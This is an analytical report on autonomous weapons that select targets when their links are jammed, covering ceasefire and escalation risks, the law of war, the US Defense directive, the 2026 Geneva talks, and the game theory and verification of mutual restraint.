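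An army can reduce this danger by using several kinds of recognition software, limiting how many identical weapons are in the air at once, and launching them in small groups with time for inspection in between. Each measure has a drawback. Small groups, for instance, are easier for air defences to shoot down.

The law of war does not permit the exchange in the formula. An army planning an attack must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but it cannot offset an unlawful attack on civilians with successes elsewhere. The calculation can show that a weapon is not worth using even on military grounds, but a favourable result does not make its use lawful.

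### Ceasefires, crises and threats

A weapon without a communications link can't be called off when a ceasefire begins. Suppose two governments agree at noon to stop fighting at 3 p.m. A weapon launched at 11:30 a.m. with enough fuel for nine hours could still attack as late as 8:30 p.m. The side it hits would have to decide whether the attack was an accident or a breach, and the side that launched it might not know the attack had happened.

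The simplest protection is a time limit that the weapon enforces itself, since a clock works without a communications link. If every weapon has to stop attacking an hour after launch, the governments can end launches an hour before the ceasefire begins. Shorter limits make ceasefires safer, but they make a weapon built to wait for an enemy radar much less useful. The governments could also delay the ceasefire until the last weapon has expired, but ordinary fighting would then continue for several more hours.

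Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, with comparing a weapon that no one can call back to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys. Even if the weapon never attacks anyone by mistake, troops have to avoid its area as they would a minefield.

In a crisis where fighting has not begun, a machine could start the war. A Harpy can't return to base, so launching one is already a decision to use force. Scharre points out that a reusable drone is different, because a government might send it to patrol a disputed border during a period of tension. If the drone can attack without human approval, the government has also delegated the decision to start fighting. The drone might correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it even though no leader wanted a war. If a force flies 20 such patrols a day for ten days, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of an unwanted attack,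 the chance of at least one such attack is about 18 percent.

Two sets of weapons might also react to each other faster than people can follow. Scharre compares this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. Automated trading contributed to the fall, though investigators have disagreed about the causes. Regulators responded with automatic halts to trading when prices fall too quickly, but no regulator can halt a war for both sides at once. The comparison has limits, since a drone takes minutes to reach its target and a trade takes a fraction of a second, so people have more time to intervene if they can still communicate with the drone.

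Some arguments about deterrence treat the inability to recall a weapon as an advantage. A threat to retaliate is weak if the enemy expects the government to back down. If the weapons are already in the air and will attack any ship that crosses a certain line, the government can no longer back down, and the enemy knows this when deciding whether to cross. The enemy also gains nothing by jamming the link or killing the commanders, because the weapons need no further orders.

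Weapons that nobody can call back can deter an enemy from crossing a line only if the enemy knows about them, believes that nobody can stop them, and is safe if it stays on its own side. If software errors sometimes cause the weapons to attack ships that have not crossed, the enemy has less reason to comply and more reason to destroy the weapons first. A fishing boat that drifts over the line would trigger the same attack as a warship, and both governments might then want to call the weapons back.

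## Do law and policy allow a weapon to decide when its link is gone?

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets, but the ordinary law of war applies to them. Neither that law nor American policy requires a person to approve each attack. Both do set conditions that are harder to meet when nobody can reach the weapon.

### What an attacker has to do

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine, Russia, Britain and China have joined it. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, although the United States accepts the basic rules as binding.

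*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarises attackers' main duties, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. It is much easier for software to identify an air-defence radar as a military target than to tell whether a man holding a rifle is a combatant.

Proportionality is harder still to judge, because the military advantage of an attack can change after launch. Suppose a commander accepts the risk of killing two lorry drivers to destroy a bridge that an enemy tank column is about to cross. An hour later the column turns back, and the bridge is hardly worth attacking. When the drone arrives, its camera shows the same bridge and the same two lorries. It cannot show that the attack has become disproportionate, because the tanks are 30 kilometres away.

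### Cancelling an attack that nobody can reach

Under Article 57 of the protocol, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. That hardly matters while the link works, because whoever notices the problem can stop the attack.

Suppose a crew launches a Harpy at 11:30 to search for an enemy radar, and at noon a scout reports that 20 villagers have taken shelter beside the radar. Headquarters knows enough to cancel the attack but has no way to do so. The Harpy could still turn away, but its seeker, which detects radar signals, cannot detect the villagers.

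Defenders of such weapons can reply that the law does not require the impossible, and that lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available when he decided. That argument is persuasive for a shell, but less so the longer a weapon flies. If there is a 2 percent chance each hour that something will make the attack unlawful, the chance is about one in 3,000 for a shell that flies for a minute and 17 percent for a weapon that flies for nine hours. A commander who launches the second weapon can foresee that he may well need to cancel the attack.

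Article 57 also requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions when choosing how to attack, including which weapon to use. If a cable-guided drone could destroy the same radar at a similar cost and risk, the commander would struggle to justify a weapon he cannot recall. He has a better case if the radar is 100 kilometres away and nothing else can reach it.

He can also carry out part of the duty in advance by setting engagement limits. A one-hour limit would cut the 17 percent in the example to 2 percent. But the villagers beside the radar would be safe only if the weapon could detect people and were programmed to avoid them.

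### Lawful in an empty desert

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, made the best-known case that autonomous weapons can be lawful. They separated weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of a lawful weapon. Using a weapon with poor recognition software in a town would be unlawful, but a commander might lawfully use it against tanks in an empty desert or warships far from any shipping lane. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly concludes that distinction restricts when and where militaries may use these weapons but cannot support a blanket ban.

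Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that software would soon be able to judge military advantage by itself. They suggested programming the weapon with cautious limits on civilian harm, which people could adjust as the battle changed. People can't adjust those limits without a link, so the argument is weaker for a jammed weapon than for a supervised one, unless the limits are strict enough from the start to remain adequate through any likely change in the battle.

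The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts other autonomous weapons, according to A News. It is concerned that a person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where, and so cannot reliably limit the harm.

The two sides might well agree about the tanks in the desert, but they disagree about weapons that target people and about how far to trust commanders. Schmitt and Thurnher's approach depends on each commander assessing the risk honestly, often under fire and with incomplete information. A ban is easier to apply and check, but it would also rule out some attacks that existing law permits, such as sending a drone against soldiers in an isolated trench. An army may lawfully shell that trench, even though artillery can't recognise surrender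 either.

Losing the link does not by itself make a weapon unpredictable. A drone that always returns home when jammed is very predictable, and one that attacks only radars for the next 30 minutes may be predictable enough. A weapon that has also lost satellite navigation is harder to judge, because it may be outside its permitted area without detecting it. If states banned unpredictable weapons, manufacturers would have to test their products as thoroughly under jamming as without it.

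### Who is responsible?

The law of war puts duties on states and people, so software cannot be held responsible. Michael Carey's post for the Lieber Institute describes his own map-based scheme and a proposal by David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. Under Omand's proposal, a commander would give numerical weights to the checks that the law requires, and the weapon would act on those weights and keep a record. Whoever set the weights would be responsible for what the weapon did. But a commander may have little idea how changing a weight from 0.7 to 0.8 affects which lorry the weapon attacks, and would then be taking responsibility for a choice he did not understand.

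State responsibility and criminal guilt are separate. Under the protocol, a state answers for what its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation. To convict a person of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove the person's state of mind, such as intent. If a commander programs sensible limits into a well-tested weapon and it kills a family, he may have committed no crime.

Some states want new rules to close this gap, according to Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva (Reuters, via ThePrint).

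Human approval doesn't guarantee that anybody will be punished. US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003, although the crew had decided to fire. Investigators could at least reconstruct what the crew had seen and why it fired, whereas a jammed drone may destroy its records when it explodes. An army can preserve some evidence by saving a copy of the drone's orders, map and software at base before every launch, but this won't show what the drone detected just before it exploded.

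### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A commander could exercise that judgement by approving a target seconds before impact, or by choosing the weapon, area and time limit hours earlier. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and foreign leaders often cite a nonexistent American requirement for a human in the loop.

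The directive controls how the department develops and fields autonomous weapons. It defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of one model. The Bumblebee at Borysivka would be semi-autonomous under this definition, and so would a missile sent after one chosen ship. A Harpy searching for any radar in an area would be autonomous.

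Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, that testing covers enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

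Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and drones. Little is publicly known about how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether that had changed, a Pentagon official would not discuss individual weapons.

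The most important provision for a weapon that has lost its link requires it to complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must either end the attack or get further input from an operator. A jammed weapon can't get that input, so it must end the attack if it can't stay within those constraints.

But losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule. A Harpy that still has an accurate clock and position can stay within its limits without the link, so it may carry on. If it also loses satellite navigation and can no longer determine its position, it should break off. The directive therefore gives an army more reason to fit its weapons with good clocks and navigation than with better radios.

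The Pentagon's directive requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming and degraded communications. But it specifies that this does not mean getting risk as low as possible "by never engaging targets".

### The clause on lost communications

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not start choosing its own targets if communications degraded or failed. The weapon could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version does not contain this clause. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, discusses the update in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

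| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not choose new targets | No specific clause |
| Limits that trigger "stop or ask" | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate provision still requires legal reviews |

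Removing the clause had a limited effect. The clause never applied to weapons that the Pentagon had approved as autonomous, so officials could already approve a drone that searched for targets by itself when jammed. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing targets when it loses its link has such a mode, so it would still need approval.

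The old clause was better at preventing accidents caused by design errors. It required engineers to make sure that a weapon did not choose new targets after losing contact, regardless of what they intended it to do. The newer test depends on what the weapon is intended to do. A drone might have target-recognition software that nobody means to use for unapproved attacks, and a poorly written lost-link routine could still activate it. Testing ought to catch this, but with a specific rule, testers would know to look for it.

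The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles creates a further difficulty because an uncrewed vessel's supervisor, unlike a warship's crew, usually depends on a link. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the system fails, and it counts jamming as a cause of failure. Together, these definitions suggest that a weapon needs some safe response to jamming to qualify for the exemption, such as limiting its fire to incoming missiles, though the directive does not state this explicitly.

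The 90 days that the White House gave the Pentagon to update the directive ended on 3 September 2026. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood 2026), a draft dated 3 November, still uses the 2023 definition as the Pentagon's. This suggests that the Pentagon had not published a new definition by then, but it is weak evidence about whether the rest of the directive had changed.

### Congress and a supplier's contract

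A department can rewrite its own directive, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an emergency, so ARI wants Congress to write a minimum of human involvement into law. The wording of that law would determine which weapons could continue after being jammed. If a person had to select every target, a Harpy could not search for radars after losing its link, but a Bumblebee could finish its attack. If a person only had to authorise the launch and set the limits, both could continue.

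Anthropic, an American AI company, tried to set a stricter limit through its contract with the Pentagon. On 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop restrictions on the military's use of the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

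The dispute was partly about whether the supplier or the government should decide how the model could be used. Existing law and the directive allow some weapons to choose targets without a link, so "any lawful purpose" could include them. Anthropic's restriction was stricter than the government's policy. A supplier may know better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes, which is a good reason to take its warning seriously. But a supplier does not answer to voters for how the country fights, and a military could replace it with a less cautious one.

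### Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China

Britain long used an unusually narrow definition of autonomous systems. Its 2017 doctrine, which Lundgren and Wood quote, described them as able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A Harpy recognises radar signals but does not understand intent, so Britain could arguably have bought one without contradicting that statement. A 2022 doctrine softened the definition but still ruled out developing armed autonomous aircraft. The armed forces minister later insisted that commanders must be able to take the human out of the loop "when required", which is hard to reconcile with that position.

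Ukraine's official position that people must make every decision to strike is stricter than American policy. It seems to conflict with Mykhailo Fedorov's account of strikes in Crimea by drones that chose their own targets. If his account is accurate, Ukraine either made an exception or counted the decision to launch as the human decision.

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegation called human control important but wanted each state to choose what form it took, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript. The delegation saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Under that approach, Russia could argue that it controlled the antenna-less drone in Zaporizhzhia by choosing the petrol station before launch. That argument would not make the attack lawful, because a civilian petrol station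 does not become a military target when a person selects it.

China has been more open to new law, though on limited terms. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed it among 40 countries that wanted to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, but noted that China wanted a new law to cover only their use. Such a law would still let countries develop and stockpile them. In September 2026 China's delegation welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

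### The Geneva compromise

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

On 21 November 2026, after five days of UN talks in Geneva, countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend what legal force it should have. They could propose a binding protocol, but the countries have not promised to adopt one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

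About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said the mandate was watered down.

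The result is still a clear advance on the previous review conference, in 2021, when governments agreed only to spend ten days the following year considering proposals. This time they started from a text that the experts had adopted by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The text lost some of its content during those negotiations, and Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

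In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee also approved a resolution on autonomous weapons, which the ICRC reads as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Support had grown slightly since the year before, when 156 states voted in favour at the same stage (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The full Assembly later passed that 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

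Such resolutions are not binding. The committee decides by majority, so opponents could not block the resolution as they can block a rule in Geneva. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would probably be quicker, but the countries that build most of these weapons might not join.

### What the draft rules would mean for a jammed weapon

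The experts' text covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. In den Bosch explained, in a transcript published by the UN, that the test is what a weapon can do, not what its makers designed it for. A drone that asks for approval while its link works but chooses targets itself when jammed would therefore seem to be covered even when it is not being jammed, and even if its owner calls the autonomy a backup.

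He also drew a line much like the American one. The definition covers a weapon when the people planning an attack give it a category of target and let it decide which objects belong, but not when they have picked out the particular formation it attacks. It would exclude a Bumblebee finishing an attack on one building but probably cover a Harpy, because destroying a radar can kill its crew. Lundgren and Wood think the definition is far too broad. They point out that even a system built to shoot down drones can cause deaths if debris falls on a town.

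According to In den Bosch's summary, the text requires "control and human judgment" and explains how people are to exercise them. It also requires that people be able to understand how such a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Those circumstances surely include jamming, so an army would have to establish beforehand what its weapon does without a link.

The text leaves room for disagreement over when a person must exercise control. Turkey joined the consensus but recorded its understanding that the text does not require "constant direct human control" throughout a weapon's use. In Turkey's reading, a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. Others may reject this interpretation. If it prevails, a commander could satisfy the rule before launch, and losing the link would make no legal difference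 as long as the weapon stayed within those parameters.

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", which has the same ambiguity. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. A weapon that chooses targets while its link is jammed fails this test if control means being able to intervene during the attack. It might pass on a short mission over empty ground if control covers the whole process from design to launch.

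| Rule or proposal | A Harpy hunting radars without a link | A drone hunting soldiers without a link |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US directive | Permitted after senior approval or a waiver, if it can stay within its limits | The same |
| Experts' 2026 text | Covered, and subject to human judgement and control that may come before launch | The same |
| ICRC's proposed treaty | Restricted, and banned if unpredictable | Banned |
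| Stop Killer Robots' proposal | Banned if people cannot meaningfully control it, otherwise restricted | Banned |
| Russia's stated position | Existing law only, with each state choosing its form of control | The same |

Existing law applies in every row, so a weapon that attacks civilians is unlawful however many officials have approved it.

The experts could remove much of the ambiguity over the next two years by writing a rule for lost links, possibly modeled on the Pentagon's deleted clause. If that clause were extended to every weapon that needs a link for supervision, a jammed weapon would be allowed to finish attacking a target that a person had selected, but not to select a new one. Ukraine could keep using drones like the Bumblebee under such a rule, but would have to give up supervised weapons that keep selecting targets on their own when jammed. States would still have to decide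 whether to allow the Harpy, which operates without human supervision.

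## Will states accept less effective weapons if their rivals do not?

In 2016, senior Pentagon officials disagreed in public about what the United States should do if its enemies let machines decide whom to kill. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, ruled out copying them, saying at an event covered by the NZ Herald, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." His only exception was for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He expected people working with machines to make better decisions than machines alone, so he did not think this restraint would make the United States lose a war.

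Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, was less confident. He had seen an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, aimed its gun at the source, and waited for a person to pull the trigger. He told an Army conference that it would take "nothing" to automate the last step, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). He feared that rivals with equally good software would use it more ruthlessly, because an army that worries less about killing civilians can decide faster. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the problem the "Terminator Conundrum" and asked who would want to cross the line first.

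Army leaders objected soon after Kendall spoke. General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training and doctrine, said that autonomy was not completely new, because nobody can stop an artillery shell if a school bus drives into its path. Even for far more autonomous weapons, he would have trained people study where civilians are likely to be and set rules for when to fire, as the Army already does. A Pentagon spokesman said that Kendall had not suggested changing American policy.

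Work's refusal left machines more freedom than it seemed to. According to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear*, he said in 2017 that people could launch a weapon with a list of five targets in order of priority, but that it would have to dive into the ocean or destroy itself if it did not find them. This rule can work without a communications link, so Work did not require a person to approve the attack at the moment it happened. His rule would exclude a Harpy, which attacks whatever radar it finds.

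Kendall raised the harder case of a missile whose seeker searches a few hundred square metres for an armoured vehicle, and asked whether that was meaningful human control. An area that small will usually contain one vehicle at most, so the person who chose the area has nearly chosen the target. If the same seeker searched a few hundred square kilometres, it would select the target itself.

### Do dictators prefer machines to officers?

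Work also thought that authoritarian governments might find autonomous weapons more attractive than the United States did, because such weapons let a few leaders keep the power to act. American forces rely heavily on their troops' judgement, while a dictator may fear his own troops. If he loses contact with a brigade, he might trust software he approved last month more than a colonel who could change sides.

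But a dictator who replaces a colonel with software has to trust the people who wrote it, and he can't recall the weapon once it loses its link. A ruler who cares above all about control might well have his drones programmed to fly home when jammed.

The record so far does not fit Work's prediction well. An Israeli company sells the Harpy, American warships and Patriot batteries have automatic modes, and Ukraine reportedly tested the ten drones that searched for their own targets. Russia has sent drones without antennas into Ukrainian cities, but it has also built up Rubicon, whose thousands of members include many skilled pilots. Bode et al. (2023), which examined China, Russia and the United States, argued that without global rules, what states do with such weapons will keep shaping the norms of warfare.

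Russia and Ukraine have very different governments, yet both have added autonomy to their drones under heavy jamming. This suggests that military need matters more than type of government. This example is weak evidence about China, which has not fought a comparable war.

### The choice as a game

Suppose two armies, A and B, each choose a policy before a war. Each can hold back, letting its weapons attack only targets that a person has approved, or delegate, letting them choose targets when their links fail. The scores below are invented, with A's listed first.

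| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 5 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If B delegates, A scores 1 by delegating and 0 by holding back. A therefore delegates whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1 point, although both would have scored 3 if both had held back. When both delegate, their military advantages largely cancel out, but both still suffer from wrongful attacks and the risk of accidental escalation. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to what Kendall feared.

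Now suppose that an army gains less by delegating alone, perhaps because its weapons hit its own troops or its allies withdraw their support.

| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A delegates | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 3 points for holding back and 2 for delegating. If B delegates, A gets 1 point for delegating and 0 for holding back. Both armies can hold back indefinitely, provided each trusts the other to do the same. If p is the probability that B holds back, A expects 3p points from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from delegating, so holding back is better when p is above one half.

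If the software were bad enough, an army would be worse off delegating decisions to it, even against a rival that delegated. The army would then keep humans in control without needing a promise from the other side. Whether two armies need an agreement to hold back therefore depends partly on the break-even calculation, which compares the successes an army gains by delegating with the wrongful attacks that result.

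### What a side gains when it no longer needs its links

Jamming makes it more dangerous for one side alone to forgo weapons that work without a communications link. An army that jams usually grounds its own drones too, as the Russians opposite Jakub Jajcay's team did, but an army whose weapons need no link can leave its jammers running.

Suppose B has to pause its jamming to control its own drones, and 60 percent of A's links survive as a result. If A's operators approve an attack over each surviving link and 60 percent of those attacks succeed, A scores 360 hits in 1,000 sorties. If B instead lets its drones attack without human approval, it can jam all day. If that cuts A's surviving links to 10 percent, A scores 60 hits, five-sixths fewer, even though its drones and rules haven't changed.

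In the second game, this might lower A's score for holding back alone from 0 to −4. A would then have to be more than 83 percent sure that B was holding back before doing the same, instead of 50 percent. B's reward for delegating alone may also rise. If it rises from 2 to 4, B does better by delegating when A holds back. If the same is true for A, the two armies are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

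B can jam this freely only if nearly all its forces can operate without radio. If only one in 50 of its drones chooses its own targets, continuous jamming may ground the other 49 and block its infantry's radios. Jammers that never switch off are also easy to find and attack. An army can gain the same freedom without delegating if it flies its drones on fibre-optic cable, because it can then jam their old radio frequencies while its pilots still choose every target. A rich army worried about a rival's autonomous weapons could buy more cable before deciding whether to copy them.

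### Why a promise is hard to check

Two armies playing the second game need good evidence of each other's restraint. Kendall, who later became Air Force secretary, thinks they can't get it. A weapon under human control has a mechanism that waits for a person's decision, which Kendall compares to a trigger. In a modern weapon the trigger is a switch, more likely digital than mechanical, and the decision usually reaches it over a data link. Kendall (2026) argues in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* that an army could cheat just by giving the weapon a way to close the switch by itself. To detect this, inspectors would need extremely detailed design information and intrusive access, which he says countries would refuse.

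Cheating is especially easy to hide in a drone's lost-link behaviour. A compliant drone might fly home when jammed, while a non-compliant one with the same camera and recognition software might search for a target. Inspectors who watched both fly with a working link would see no difference. They could jam the drones during the inspection, but the owner could load different software the next day.

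Some evidence is harder to hide, such as the missing antennas and readable code that investigators reported finding in Russian drones. Investigators usually find these clues only after an army has used the weapon, though a government that expects its rival to find them may still hesitate to use it. A drone that carries a normal radio and chooses targets only when jammed would leave fewer clues.

In the prisoner's dilemma, even perfect verification would not be enough, because A would still score 5 by delegating when it knew its rival was holding back. The two governments would also have to punish cheating, for example with sanctions, so that delegating alone was worth less than 3. In the second game, inspections only need to raise each side's confidence above its threshold, so imperfect inspections could be enough.

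Kendall also objects that nobody can say where a ban should begin. A supposedly defensive system can shoot down an airliner, and a ban on arming any uncrewed system would cover cruise missiles, which he expects no major power to give up. He would instead punish people who use autonomous weapons unlawfully. Designers, testers, buyers, commanders and political leaders would have a duty to ensure that a weapon complied with the law of war, and a named official might certify that it did, much as officials certify that aircraft are safe to fly.

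Kendall's proposal could make a country's own weapons safer, but it does not solve the problem of a rival's weapons, because a government that deliberately used reckless software would be unlikely to prosecute the people who ordered its use. Kendall is right that existing law applies, but people who want a treaty want something that works before an attack.

### Reasons to hold back anyway

An army may have good reasons to hold back even if its rival does not. Kendall assumes that the ruthless side gains by deciding faster, but it gains little if its software quickly attacks the wrong things. He himself repeated an example from the head of DARPA of a leading image program that described a baby holding a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat. Software has improved greatly since 2016, but an army that sends its drones after civilian lorries still kills the drivers and wastes the drones.

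An army can also make up for restraint by spending more. In the earlier example of weapons flown under jamming, delegation raised the success rate from 24 to 42 percent. An army that required human approval could get the same number of successes by flying 75 percent more sorties. The United States might be able to afford that, while Ukraine would have trouble finding the crews. Restraint is easier for the side with more money and people, though that side may have to fight on the weaker side's territory, where the jamming is worst.

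Unreliable weapons also endanger the forces that use them. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force stopped the batteries from firing without its permission. The American military accepted a less effective weapon to avoid killing its own pilots, although Iraq had promised nothing in return. The risk was acceptable because few Iraqi missiles were arriving. A country under heavier attack might have let the batteries keep firing without permission and accepted the loss of some of its own aircraft.

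Work defended the Pentagon's slow testing for a similar reason. He wanted commanders to be convinced that their machines would do exactly what was expected, "reliably and repeatedly". A rival that skips such tests may get its weapons to the front sooner, but its commanders will be taking a risk every time they launch one. Work admitted that the more cautious side was not guaranteed to win.

Armies might also agree to limits narrow enough to reduce their effectiveness only slightly. Requiring human approval reduces effectiveness most against targets such as an air-defence battery that keeps moving and is protected by its own jammers. A rule that let autonomous weapons attack radars and missile launchers, but not people, would allow autonomy where armies gain most from it, so they would have less reason to cheat than under a complete ban. The rule would still reduce effectiveness substantially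 in a war like Ukraine's, where drones spend much of their time hunting infantry.

Limits on where weapons may be used could be easier to check than limits on their software. If two countries agreed to keep weapons that cannot receive a recall order out of each other's cities, a drone without an antenna found in one of those cities would be strong evidence of a breach. A drone with a radio would be harder to judge, because it might have lost contact by accident.

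### A general's case for moving first

David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, and his co-author Flanagan take a position much closer to Kendall's. In their Foreign Affairs article *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), they write, "The side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." They say that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes, and that Ukraine and Russia have both turned to onboard software because no commander can count on continuous control.

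They expect armies to go further and build formations of air, ground and sea machines that coordinate their attacks while out of contact. They call this "autonomy from launch" and acknowledge that it barely exists yet. They estimate that thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, among millions that are remotely controlled. Their forecast that such formations will decide wars therefore rests on informed judgement rather than observation.

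Petraeus and Flanagan's best battlefield example even supports human control, at least when communications work. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground vehicles and drones, exposing no soldiers in the first assault. Pilots in separate places watched shared video and controlled the machines by hand. Petraeus and Flanagan say that good planning and disciplined communications kept the brigade from losing any machine to jamming.

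Petraeus and Flanagan's recommendations are more cautious than their prediction. They want commanders to set engagement limits beforehand and people to keep making the decisions about escalation. In one of their examples, machines may attack enemy armour in a defined corridor but need a person's confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. If the link has failed, the confirmation can't arrive, so the weapon has to hold fire there. They therefore accept that weapons will be less effective in some places, whatever the rival does.

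In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) agree that human approval of each strike comes too late, and they want people to decide earlier.

Petraeus and Flanagan also warn of accidental escalation, one of the harms in the game when both sides delegate. They write mostly about how the United States could delegate first, and much less about how governments might avoid that outcome. They report that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. At Ukraine's pace, an arms inspector's findings would be out of date within two weeks.

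### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is reorganising itself around uncrewed weapons. On 30 September 2026, its head, Pete Hegseth, started Project Agincourt, a year-long effort to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. An earlier programme, Replicator, was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 but delivered only hundreds, according to Petraeus and Flanagan.

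A memo of 30 November 2026 set deadlines for establishing the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Project staff were to issue guidance on robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of that month, and send President Trump a proposed commander by 7 January 2027. The command, still a plan as of early December 2026, is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

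Accounts differ on how far the plan depends on Congress. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. National Law Review says that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress. It adds that the Senate must confirm the commander and that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed its own Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with more limited buying powers. The Army has ordered faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance, and aims to field them by the 2028 fiscal year.

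This does not prove that the United States has decided to let weapons choose targets when jammed. The command's stated mission is to build affordable uncrewed forces at scale, and a person can fly an uncrewed aircraft remotely. But an army that buys thousands of drones with target-recognition software could later use an update to change what they do when they lose contact. A rival that saw these purchases would have trouble telling how the United States meant to use the drones, and might let its own weapons choose targets as a precaution.

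### What people say when restraint has a price

Public opinion could give a government a reason to forgo autonomous weapons. Many Americans dislike the idea of them when pollsters ask without giving context. In an early survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55 percent of American adults opposed their use. Campaigners cite such results because the law of war refers to the "dictates of public conscience".

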